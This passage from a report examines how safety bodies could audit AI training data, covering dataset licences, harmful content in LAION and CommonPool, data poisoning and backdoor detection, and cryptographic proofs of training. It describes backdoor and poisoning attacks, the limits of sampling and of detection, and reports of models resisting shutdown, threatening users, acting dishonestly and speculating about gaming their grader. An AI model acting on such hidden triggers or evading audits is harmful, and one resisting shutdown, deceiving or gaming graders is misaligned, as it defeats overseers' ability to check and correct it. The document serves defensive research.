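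The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling for xAI would not decide whether the law is constitutional. As under the AI Act, the trade-secret objection is also weaker when a laboratory gives its records to a safety body in confidence.

### Missing and wrong licences

Records can also contain unintended errors. According to MIT Sloan, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers at MIT and elsewhere, traces datasets from their origin to their use in AI. Its audit, first published in 2023, examined more than 1,800 text datasets, most of them for post-training. The audit found that more than 70 per cent had no stated licence on popular hosting sites, and it reported error rates above 50 per cent. The researchers reduced the share with no known licence to about 30 per cent by tracing the datasets back to their creators. The correct licences were often stricter than those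 listed on the hosting sites.

Such errors can build up through ordinary copying. Suppose a university releases a set of questions for non-commercial use. Someone combines it with 50 other sets and uploads the collection under a licence that permits any use. A company then downloads the collection and copies that licence into its own record. The company has recorded what it saw, but it has no permission to use the university's questions commercially.

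The 2023 figures are old, and hosting sites have changed since. Later studies have also found that a dataset's own licence often leaves out restrictions on its source material. In 2024 the same group examined nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences themselves, but more than 80 per cent of the source material in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. In 2025 researchers at LG used an AI agent to trace 2,852 datasets whose own licences seemed to allow commercial use. Only 605, or 21 per cent, still seemed commercially usable after the agent checked the datasets they were built from.

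The researchers found most of these faults by comparing records with each other, not by examining the training items. Access to the raw data would not have helped much, because a question-and-answer pair doesn't usually include its licence. To check permission, a safety body needs the original contracts and licences, not just the laboratory's own list.

### Child-abuse images in LAION-5B

Researchers needed the contents of datasets to find other faults. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen on parts of LAION-5B, a LAION list of more than 5 billion image links. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse images. Downloading those images could have been a crime even for a researcher, so Thiel had to identify them without possessing copies.

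LAION had published each link with a score that estimated how likely the image was to be unsafe. Thiel selected links with high scores and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that calculates a hash of each image and compares it with hashes of known abuse images. Unlike the file hashes described earlier, these still match after someone has resized an image. The service reported matches without showing Thiel the pictures.

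Thiel then searched for images whose numerical descriptions resembled those of the matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can lawfully handle such material, helped check the results. The search identified 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

As with poisoned documents, a random sample would probably have missed these images. A sample of a million would have had about a 16 per cent chance of including even one of those confirmed. Thiel's search was practical because LAION's records showed where to look, but the records could not show that the images were there, since legal pornography could score just as highly.

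LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, more than twice the number confirmed in the Stanford report. The Stanford search had therefore missed some, and LAION's could remove only images and links that someone had already identified. The new release also did not change copies that people had already downloaded or models they had trained.

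The method suits a safety body that must look for material it is not allowed to possess. But it depends on a trusted organisation holding a list of known items, and a body looking for dangerous chemistry would probably have to compile its own list.

### Personal data in CommonPool

CommonPool is a successor to LAION-5B. It was released in 2023 and contains 12.8 billion images with captions. Its makers documented it well by the standards of the field. They warn in its datasheet that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". They also added software that blurs faces by default, and reported that it found about 90 per cent of faces in a test.

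Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the dataset, or 12.8 million samples, and examined the contents in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. They used software to read any text in the images and flag possible names, addresses and identity numbers, then checked selected results by eye. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences, US social security numbers and birth certificates, some of them belonging to children.

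The researchers also used what they confirmed in the sample to estimate totals for the whole dataset:

| Type of image | Samples searched | Confirmed | Estimate for CommonPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés and cover letters of people with a matching online profile | 12.8 million | 168 | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Images with human faces where the blurring software found none | 100,000 | 854 | 100 million to 119 million |
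| Images from sites in US children's privacy schemes | 12.8 million | 315 | 272,000 to 358,000 |

The first two estimates are lower bounds because many résumés would not have matched the search terms and some real people have no public profile. Most of the missed faces were small, though some were clear. The third row is a count of images by website, and most of those images did not show a child.

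The datasheet's warning was correct, but it did not indicate whether the dataset held ten résumés or more than a hundred thousand. The reported success rate of the blurring software was more informative, because readers could work out that a small failure rate would affect a huge number of images. Hong and colleagues supplied the counts and showed what kinds of document were involved.

Detection software flagged about 4,100 captions as containing government identity numbers, but many of its detections across all categories were false alarms, often random strings of digits. It would also miss personal details in unusual forms, and the text search covered mainly English. The researchers therefore had to look at sensitive documents themselves. They kept the images on a secure server and altered the examples they published so that nobody could find the originals.

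Provenance records can also contain personal data. CommonPool's download tool extracts the metadata that cameras attach to photographs. In a sample of images with location tags, 28.6 per cent included a precise position, and about 6 per cent of those also included a full name. The face coordinates were published so that faces could be blurred, but they could also help someone extract the faces. A joint laboratory may therefore have to apply data-protection rules to its provenance records as well as to the datasets.

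### Facts that the contents do not show

Hong and colleagues could not tell from the images whether the people in them had agreed to their use. Many of the identity documents were on image-hosting sites, where either the owner or a criminal with data from a breach could have posted them. The researchers traced one military document with a social security number to an account in the same person's name. The copy in CommonPool came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

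Why someone shared an image can be equally hard to establish. One image showed a couple, and its caption named a high-school student at a queer event. The student had given an interview for a news article and supplied the photograph. Neither the image nor the caption could show whether the student would also have agreed to its use in training AI.

Datasets also become harder to inspect as they age. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links no longer worked, about a fifth of those because the website refused access. One site that accounted for 0.4 per cent of the sample now had a login page. If the login page was already there when CommonPool's makers collected the images, the images may not have been public. An inspector would need a dated log of the original crawl to find out.

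A finished dataset also contains no trace of most filtering decisions. CommonPool's makers downloaded 16.8 billion images and kept 12.8 billion after removing unsafe material, duplicates and images that appeared in their tests. An inspector who examined every remaining image could not tell which filter removed each of the other 4 billion. A missing image could be pornography, or a medical photograph that the software mistook for pornography.

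The maker of an item may be just as hard to identify. Software can estimate whether a person or an AI model wrote a passage, but inspectors can rarely tell from the text which model it was, and a fluent essay could come from a paid expert, a student or a chatbot. A developer that generates synthetic data, however, can easily record the model and the instructions it used. Similarly, an inspector who finds a planted passage in poisoned data may learn what the attacker wanted but not who wrote it, whereas an upload log might at least identify the account.

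### Orr's argument about reasons

Recording these facts would still not explain why a developer made its choices. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that neither a dataset's contents nor current public summaries explain them. Orr notes that the public knows leading laboratories run web crawlers, but not how the crawlers choose which pages to visit first. According to research he cites, these choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites belonging to institutions. An inspector might see this imbalance in the corpus without being able to tell whether the developer wanted it, accepted it to save money or never noticed it.

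Documentation can make the building of a dataset look more orderly than it was. In an interview study with Kate Crawford, Orr (2024) found that datasets reflect their creators' personal judgements and compromises. Creators may try several filters, abandon some and change a threshold because a deadline is near, but later tend to record a series of sensible steps. The documents Europol wrote after the fact had a similar weakness. Orr objects that such records hide the points at which someone could have challenged a decision.

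His main concern is accountability to the people whose data companies use, and his argument applies to only some safety questions. Instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous whatever the developer's reasons for including them in a dataset. But reasons matter when inspectors judge a filter. Suppose a laboratory's filter scores documents from 0 to 100 for danger and removes those above 80. The record should show whether engineers tested a limit of 60, what the stricter limit would have removed, and who chose 80. The inspectors could ask for a better filter if the engineers rejected 60 because it deleted ordinary chemistry textbooks, but they might insist on 60 if the engineers rejected it because the model scored slightly lower on a benchmark.

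Recorded reasons can be incomplete or self-serving too, so inspectors should compare them with test results from the same period. They could also rerun the filter on a sample of removed documents to see whether it behaves as the engineers described, though this would not prove that the engineers gave their real reasons.

### Open and closed datasets

Almost all of these comparisons involve open datasets, because outsiders cannot usually check closed ones. That could bias the results in either direction. A company with a large legal department may keep better licence records than volunteers on a hosting site. It may also have more to hide, and outside researchers cannot find mistakes in a corpus they cannot download. In the Kadrey case, Meta had documented in detail how it selected some of its data, but had a list of contents for only one dataset.

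LAION-5B and CommonPool were both built from Common Crawl, which OpenAI also names as a source of text for GPT-6 Astra, a closed model. The two audits examined images, and OpenAI applies its own filters, so the audits' error counts can't be used to estimate errors in OpenAI's corpus. But the audits are a reason to ask OpenAI how it measured what its filters missed.

Researchers also chose open datasets in which they expected to find problems, so the audits show that well-documented datasets can contain serious faults, but not how often this happens. A joint laboratory could measure the accuracy of its own records with fairly little work. If inspectors picked 100 datasets at random and compared each record with the original licence or contract, they could estimate the share of records with errors to within about 10 percentage points. They wouldn't need to open any training documents for this,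 but they would have to look inside the datasets to check the records' descriptions of the contents.

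## What experiments show about judging a model from its data

Inspecting a dataset is worth the legal and practical trouble only if inspectors can learn something about the model from it. Even if a safety body had a complete copy of the raw data and permission to read all of it, its inspectors would have to find the harmful items, recognise them and work out how they affected the model. Researchers have measured how well people and software do this, mostly using datasets and models they had altered themselves so that they knew the right answers.

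### The chance of finding a bad item in a sample

If k of the N documents in a corpus are bad and inspectors draw n documents at random, the chance that they meet at least one bad document is about:

1 − (1 − k/N)^n

Here k/N is the chance that a single draw picks a bad document, and (1 − k/N)^n is the chance that every draw misses.

If a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including any of them. For a 95 per cent chance, inspectors need to sample roughly 3N/k documents, where N is the size of the corpus and k is the number of poisoned documents. Here that is 12 million. At a minute each, reading them would take 200,000 hours, or about a year's work for 100 people. If readers recognised only one poisoned document in ten, they would need to read 120 million to have the same chance of finding one.

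The same 4,000 documents are enough to measure a common problem. If 4 per cent of the corpus is bad, the sample will contain about 160 bad documents, and the estimated share will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of the true share. This margin is 1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 4,000), and it hardly depends on the size of the corpus.

| Bad items | Chance that 4,000 draws include one | Draws needed for a 95 per cent chance |
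|---|---|---|
| 40 million in a billion (4 per cent) | Almost certain | 74 |
| 1 million in a billion (0.1 per cent) | 98 per cent | About 3,000 |
| 250 in a billion | 0.1 per cent | About 12 million |
| 250 in 100,000 | More than 99.9 per cent | About 1,200 |

The last row is closer to a post-training dataset. A small team could read all 1,200 items in a few days, so the difficulty is recognising a bad item when they see it.

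### China's sampling standard

China's rules use samples of this size. The 2024 technical document described earlier is now a national standard, in force since 1 November 2025. The standard, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), keeps the same sample sizes and pass marks and applies them separately to each type of data, such as text or images. These figures are in an appendix of reference methods. Under the main text, a provider must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

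The manual check has a pass mark of 96 per cent, so it would almost always fail a corpus with 6 per cent bad content and pass one with 2 per cent. It would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents in a billion.

The software check covers at least a tenth of the data, so it would probably scan about 25 of those 250 documents. But it uses keywords and classifiers to look for content such as incitement to subvert the state, discrimination or breaches of privacy, and a poisoned document need not contain any of these. The standard deals with backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) in its section on models, and providers must regularly inspect the model for them.

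The standard also requires providers to keep records. Assessors pick at least 1,000 items that the provider collected itself and look for details such as a timestamp and a source. Providers may not use commercial data if the seller can't support its assurances about the data's source, quality and safety. A Chinese assessor is therefore supposed to check the records, the contents and the model.

### The experiment behind the 250-document figure

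The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The hidden behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

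The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

If an attacker needs the same number of documents whatever the size of the corpus, random samples become less useful as corpora grow. Inspectors of a corpus ten times larger would have to draw ten times as many documents for the same chance of finding one of the attacker's.

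Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in post-training. They taught existing models to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The pretraining result has several limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtle political loyalty might take more documents to teach. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, while Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another planted behaviour, in which the model switched from English to German. Most importantly, the researchers did not test whether a behaviour planted in pretraining survives the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot.

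Results differ on whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a planted behaviour survived clean post-training in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on pretraining benchmarks and almost never showed the behaviour without the trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), post-training removed most of the effect, leaving about 40 per cent in models of 65 million parameters and less than 15 per cent in those of 709 million and 1.3 billion. That study planted a general preference rather than a response to a trigger, which may explain why the results differ.

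The amount of poison also affects whether a sample will reveal it. The behaviour that survived in the first of these studies came from poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data, far more than 250 documents in a billion. A sample of 4,000 documents will probably include some of the poison if an attack on a finished chatbot needs 0.1 per cent, but almost certainly won't if 250 documents are enough. Nobody has yet settled how much is needed for models of commercial size, so a safety body should not treat a clean sample as evidence that a corpus is free of poison.

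### Predicting side effects by reading the data

Inspectors may read every item in a small dataset and still misjudge how it will affect a model. Fine-tuning (further training on a chosen dataset) can change a model's behaviour on subjects that the dataset never mentions. For example, researchers found that fine-tuning on outdated bird names made a model behave as if it were the 19th century.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used software to search for datasets of this kind and kept 6,575 of them. Most have about 150 prompts and responses. Fine-tuning a model on any one of them makes it more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or acting distressed. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it apologised repeatedly when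 criticised.

The team then asked machine-learning researchers to read datasets from a set of 64 and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check made 168 predictions.

| | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour the dataset was chosen for |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63 per cent | 21 per cent |
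| GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model | 86 per cent | 57 per cent |

Guessing does so well in the first column because many datasets cause several behaviours. Two-thirds of the datasets in the study made models more likely to resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have scored about 67 per cent, more than the researchers did. The AI model often gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. The second column is therefore better evidence that the model was good at the task, although it also shows that the model failed to name the intended behaviour in more than four cases out of ten.

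The participants worked quickly, taking a median of 2.6 minutes per prediction. They saw ten examples at first and opened more in only about a third of cases. A professional inspector would have more time, but would not have a list of eight behaviours certain to include the right answer. When Ye and colleagues gave an AI model no list and allowed it four guesses per dataset, none of its guesses matched the intended behaviour for 19 per cent of the datasets in the full collection.

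The software searched for datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so the experiment can't show how often an ordinary dataset has a surprising effect. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the team trained a model on the same data again. But the results are good evidence that a dataset may be unsafe even when an expert has read it and found nothing wrong. A safety body should have both people and AI models read post-training data, and treat their assessments as predictions to test.

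### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

A side effect of this kind has reached a commercial product, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic trained the model in business skills and in dealing with hostile AI agents. According to the *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed the training from Opus 4.8.

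The removal had a drawback. In a simulated year of running a vending-machine business, Opus 4.8 did not repeat Opus 4.7's misconduct, but scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals. At the highest effort setting, it finished with about $3,000, compared with about $10,900 for Opus 4.7.

An inspector who read a description such as "business negotiation" would have had little reason to object to the training. Ye and colleagues call the material an ordinary-looking dataset. Anthropic refers only to "training" and to its monitoring of "training environments", so the material may have included tasks the model attempted as well as a fixed set of texts. The company does not explain how it traced the dishonesty to this training. It could remove the cause only because it knew which training the model had received, and a safety body would also need a record of that training.

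When a model learns from its own attempts, inspectors can read those attempts. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts, had an AI model summarise them and asked researchers to review the summaries and related transcripts. In about 0.1 per cent of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. A sample of 4,000 would have contained about four such episodes, whereas the larger sample let reviewers see the different forms this speculation took.

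### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a "student" model acquires a trait from data that a "teacher" model generated, even though the data does not mention the trait. In experiments that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025, a teacher that favoured a particular animal generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to favour the same animal. Cloud and colleagues saw similar effects with computer code and written reasoning, and some students picked up harmful tendencies.

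The effect was strongest when teacher and student started from the same underlying model and mostly disappeared otherwise. This suggests that the numbers do not contain a message that a reader could decipher. Learning to imitate the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and if both started with the same weights, that shift can also pass on other traits.

A content audit is of little use here because two lists of numbers can look equally harmless when only one came from a teacher with a dangerous trait. A provenance record could include a line such as "generated by version 3 of our own model, under the attached instructions". An inspector would then know which model to test for unwanted traits and whether the student shares its origins. The instructions belong in the record because they can give a teacher a trait it does not normally have.

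A record of which model generated the training data identifies only a possible source of problems. Inspectors still have to test both that model (the teacher) and the model trained on its data (the student), and a false entry would lead them to test the wrong teacher. If a member state supplies a joint laboratory with AI-generated data, the laboratory should ask for access to the teacher. Keeping a copy would be safest, since the state may later replace or delete the original.

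In experiments by Ye and colleagues, methods based on subliminal learning were better at passing on preferences than at producing open-ended behaviours. The methods also produced datasets that affected models from different families, so inspectors cannot assume that data is harmless just because the teacher and student are unrelated.

### Training a small model as a test

Inspectors can test such predictions by comparing a small model trained on the data with one that was not, as suggested earlier for the restricted technical reports. Ye and colleagues measured how well results from one small model carry over to others. They identified their datasets using a model of 1.7 billion parameters, then trained five others of between 1 billion and 14 billion. For 72 per cent of the datasets, the effect appeared in all five.

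The result is less reassuring for the datasets that inspectors would most want to test, those whose effect none of three AI models had predicted. In these cases, the effect appeared in all five trained models only 53 per cent of the time. A trial that finds nothing may therefore have missed an effect that a different small model would have shown. A trial also detects only the behaviours that inspectors thought to measure, so they should use a wide range of tests and repeat the training at least once.

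Nobody has to read the data in such a trial, so it could also work for the hospital records, if the law allows the extra processing and the inspectors control the tests. This kind of trial is much less practical for a whole pretraining corpus, because each one would be a large training run.

### Tests of the finished model

If the data no longer exists, or nobody will release it, a safety body has to examine the model itself. Researchers test how well this works by giving models a secret behaviour and asking auditors, often AI models, to find it.

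In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model from 2025, which could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs through conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue.

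Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. The auditor, using conversation alone, found an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. The best tool helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and much less with those that had learned from examples of it. Tools that examine a model's internal workings did worse overall than the best conversational ones. A stronger auditor would probably succeed more often, though better-hidden behaviours could reduce its success rate.

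Backdoor triggers are harder to identify. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In its test setting, the auditor has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Three automated search methods never recovered the planted trigger. They found other strings of text that made the model misbehave, which is a warning sign but does not show what the attacker did.

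In a simpler method, researchers tested about 24,000 candidate strings and ranked them by how often each set off the behaviour. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but only because they had put the trigger on the list. An inspector would have to guess it, and a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces gives 10 billion possible two-piece phrases.

Auditors do better when they have something to compare the model with. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a model's answers before and after fine-tuning. It first looks for the tasks on which the model's predictions changed most, then for words or phrases that keep appearing only in the new answers. The method was tested on 216 models that attackers might have taught to insert biased content into one kind of task, such as writing verse. It worked across a range of settings, with few false alarms on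 clean models, and did better when the poisoning was stronger. It assumes that the poisoned task is on the auditor's list, which had 141 tasks.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that does not require the auditor to know what behaviour to look for. The auditor trains a reference model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. For all eight models with backdoors, prompts related to the hidden behaviour ranked well above chance. But the method assumes that the reference model is clean. A joint laboratory that uses a public model as its reference would have to consider whether that model and the suspect model were both trained on the same poisoned web pages. The test prompts also have to include some that are close to the trigger.

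None of these four designs compares auditors who have the training data with auditors who don't, so they can't show how much the data would have helped. The auditing game described at the start doesn't show this either, because the teams that succeeded had the model's weights as well as its training data.

The data would be most useful for finding candidate triggers. Software could list unusual phrases that recur in the corpus, and inspectors could try each one on the model, as Hughes and colleagues did with their 24,000 strings. Inspectors would only need to include a poisoned document's phrase in the test, not recognise the document by reading it. This would still miss triggers that are not fixed phrases. In some of the *ToxScreen* models, for example, the behaviour appears when a user writes in a certain style or mentions a particular person.

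## Proving that a declared dataset is the one used in training

Inspectors who test a model with candidate triggers from a corpus learn little if the laboratory trained the model on a different corpus. Provenance records and content audits cannot rule this out. To link the declared dataset to the model, the laboratory has to fix the dataset's contents in advance and then prove that it used them in training.

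### A commitment to four documents

A commitment fixes the contents of a dataset, and laboratories can build one as a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, which combines a list of hashes (like those suggested for copyright cases) into a single hash called the root. For example, a dataset might have four documents, A to D. The hashes below are invented and shortened from the usual 64 characters to four.

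| Hash | Calculated from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The text of each document | A: 71c4, B: 0e9b, C: d25f, D: 8a30 |
| Pair AB | 71c4 joined to 0e9b | 9d12 |
| Pair CD | d25f joined to 8a30 | 4a77 |
| Root | 9d12 joined to 4a77 | c83e |

The laboratory gives the safety body the root, c83e, before training starts. Months later, an inspector wants to confirm that document C was in the dataset. The laboratory sends her C, the hash of D (8a30) and the hash of the pair AB (9d12). She hashes C and gets d25f. She joins this to 8a30 and hashes the result to get 4a77, then joins 9d12 to that and hashes again to get c83e. This matches the root, so C was in the dataset when the laboratory made the commitment. An altered C would have given her a different root.

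For a dataset of a billion documents, she would need only about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte, besides the document itself.

She cannot read the other documents from the root, but she now has the hash of D and can test guesses against it. If D is a patient's record in a standard layout, she could hash every plausible combination of diagnosis and date until one matched. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a long random number to each document before hashing it.

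A hash can also cover a document's provenance record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) includes each item's source, licence and preprocessing in the item's hash. The laboratory then cannot rewrite the licence field after a publisher complains, though it could have entered the wrong licence originally.

### How proof of training data works

A commitment alone does not show that the laboratory trained on the dataset. In 2021, researchers introduced proof of learning, a method for settling disputes over who had trained a model. The developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and records the data used between them. A verifier repeats parts of the training and compares the results with the checkpoints. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later work showed that a cheat could produce records that passed this check,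 using fewer resources than honest training requires.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which they call proof of training data. They want to catch even a developer who spends more on the deception than on the original training. Their method works like this:

1. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes, adds a random number and hashes the result. This produces a seed.
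2. A public formula turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order in which it will see the data.
3. The developer trains the model and saves regular checkpoints.
4. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.
5. The verifier recalculates the seed and checks the starting weights and the order of the data.
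6. The verifier tests each segment of training between two checkpoints for signs that the model had just seen the declared data, and re-runs a few segments in full.

A developer can sometimes make a training log fit data that it did not use, and the seed is meant to prevent this. Choi and colleagues argue that changing even one character of the dataset changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the entire data order. A developer that declared a false dataset would have to accept whatever order that dataset's hashes produced, and its real checkpoints would not fit that order. Choi and colleagues give reasons to think this safeguard is very hard to get around, but they have not proved it.

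Re-running a segment never gives exactly the same weights, because computer hardware introduces small differences. The verifier therefore compares the gap between the two results with the distance the weights travelled during the segment:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Wᵢ₋₁ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, Wᵢ is the developer's reported checkpoint at the end, and Ŵᵢ is the verifier's own result. If the weights moved about 10 units and Wᵢ and Ŵᵢ are 0.1 apart, the error is 1 per cent. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed limit.

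Re-running is expensive, so the verifier uses a cheaper test on every segment. A model briefly overfits to text it has just trained on, which means that it predicts this text slightly better than similar text it has never seen. The verifier measures the difference using the model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts a text:

memorisation = average loss on unseen documents − loss on this document

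If the average loss on unseen documents is 3.2 and the loss on a declared document is 3.1, the memorisation score is 0.1. For documents in the seventh segment, the score should jump at the seventh checkpoint and then gradually fade.

The same measurements give an upper limit on how much of a segment the developer skipped. The verifier sets a threshold at the jump in score that 10 per cent of unseen documents fall below. If 5 per cent of the segment's declared documents fall below that threshold, the developer skipped at most about half of the segment (5 ÷ 10). A high limit does not prove that anything is missing, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to re-run.

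### What the experiments caught and missed

Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also found the brief overfitting in three Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, whose makers published the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training.

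The tests exposed transcripts that either joined two training runs or contained invented checkpoints. They also distinguished honestly reported segments from those that had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data.

Undeclared extra data was harder to find. Choi and colleagues added either 50 per cent more of the same kind of text or 5 per cent of computer code to one segment of training. The overfitting test did not detect the additions, since a verifier can't test documents it doesn't have. But the weights moved suspiciously far during the segment, and re-running the segment exposed the difference.

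The new tests used 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training when the verifier sampled 1 per cent of the data. Re-running two of the 18 training segments would take about another 11 per cent of the original training compute.

Choi and colleagues say their method cannot detect small additions of data, including data that violates copyright or plants backdoors. This is a serious gap for a safety body. A set of 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would fill about half of one of their training batches, and each segment contained 1,000 batches. The method is better at showing that a developer used most of the declared data than at showing that the developer used nothing else.

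The verifier also needs access to the data, weights and code, and to hardware that can repeat parts of the training. Copyright, privacy law and national restrictions therefore apply to this check much as they do to a content audit.

### Checking a transcript without reading it

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to keep the training transcript confidential. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the data, settings and checkpoints, and later loads the originals onto a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, re-runs selected segments of the training and reports whether the checks passed. It can also run programs that both sides have agreed on, such as a search of the data for code that exploits security flaws. The verifier never reads the data,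 but the data's originators would still have to permit its transfer to the cluster.

Shavit's scheme is also meant to catch training runs that a developer does not declare. AI chips would occasionally log a hash of the weights in their memory, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that explained each hash. He estimates that checking 771 chips a year from a developer with 100,000 would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ calculations within 30 days of its end. The estimate assumes that chips log a hash every ten days on average and that inspectors know about all the developer's chips.

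Shavit presented this as a design with open problems. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates data as it trains, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance. Choi and colleagues' method has the same limit, which now rules out using either method for much of post-training.

### Training witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a method that checks training while it happens. A program on the developer's computers records every update to the model. Each record contains fingerprints of the weights and the data batch before the update, and of the weights after it. Each record also includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or alter a record without breaking the chain.

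After each update is recorded, the program uses a random number to choose whether to repeat the update and compare the results. It repeats about 1 per cent of updates. Because the choice comes after the update, the developer cannot know in advance which updates will be checked and cheat only on the others.

If each update has a 1 per cent chance of being checked, the chance of catching at least one of *k* altered updates is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. Undeclared documents spread over 250 updates would be caught about 92 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of the time if they were all in a single update. Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly through training in their tests, and found that detection was nearly certain at the amounts they considered enough for poisoning. A safety body worried about a more concentrated attack could ask for more frequent checks, which would take more resources.

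Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory on two linked processors, where the system could do some of its work while the processors exchanged data. Checking the finished record takes much less computing power, and they checked it on a single core of an ordinary processor.

The method also lets a verifier check whether a particular passage was in the training data. A safety body could use the finished model and the record, without a copy of the dataset, to check that its own test questions were absent. The search finds only exact wording. It could also compromise privacy, since someone who suspects that a particular passage from a patient's file was in the training data might be able to confirm it.

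The recording program has to run on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and secret keys, and assume that the developer cannot forge or modify it. In 2004, cryptographers broke an influential early design for hiding keys this way, two years after it was published. The assumption may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, one of the program's intended uses, but a state that wants to deceive its partners could spend far more than a leaderboard entrant on breaking the program. Protected hardware could replace the disguised code, but the safety body would then have to trust the hardware's maker.

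### Zero-knowledge proofs for fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a developer carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. The developer commits to the data and weights, rewrites the training step as a long list of equations, and answers random challenges about the equations. If any equation is false, the developer has almost no chance of answering every challenge correctly. Outsiders don't have to repeat the training or trust a program on the developer's machines.

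*zkDL* (2023) presented an early proof of this kind for training neural networks. Liu and Sharma cite a time of less than a second per update for its later version, but only for a model with 10 million parameters. Work on larger models has concentrated on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters. The proof covers the model's predictions, the calculation of how to correct them and the resulting update, while hiding the weights and the training data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one training step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps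 would take about one and a half to three days on one processor. Wang worked on both papers.

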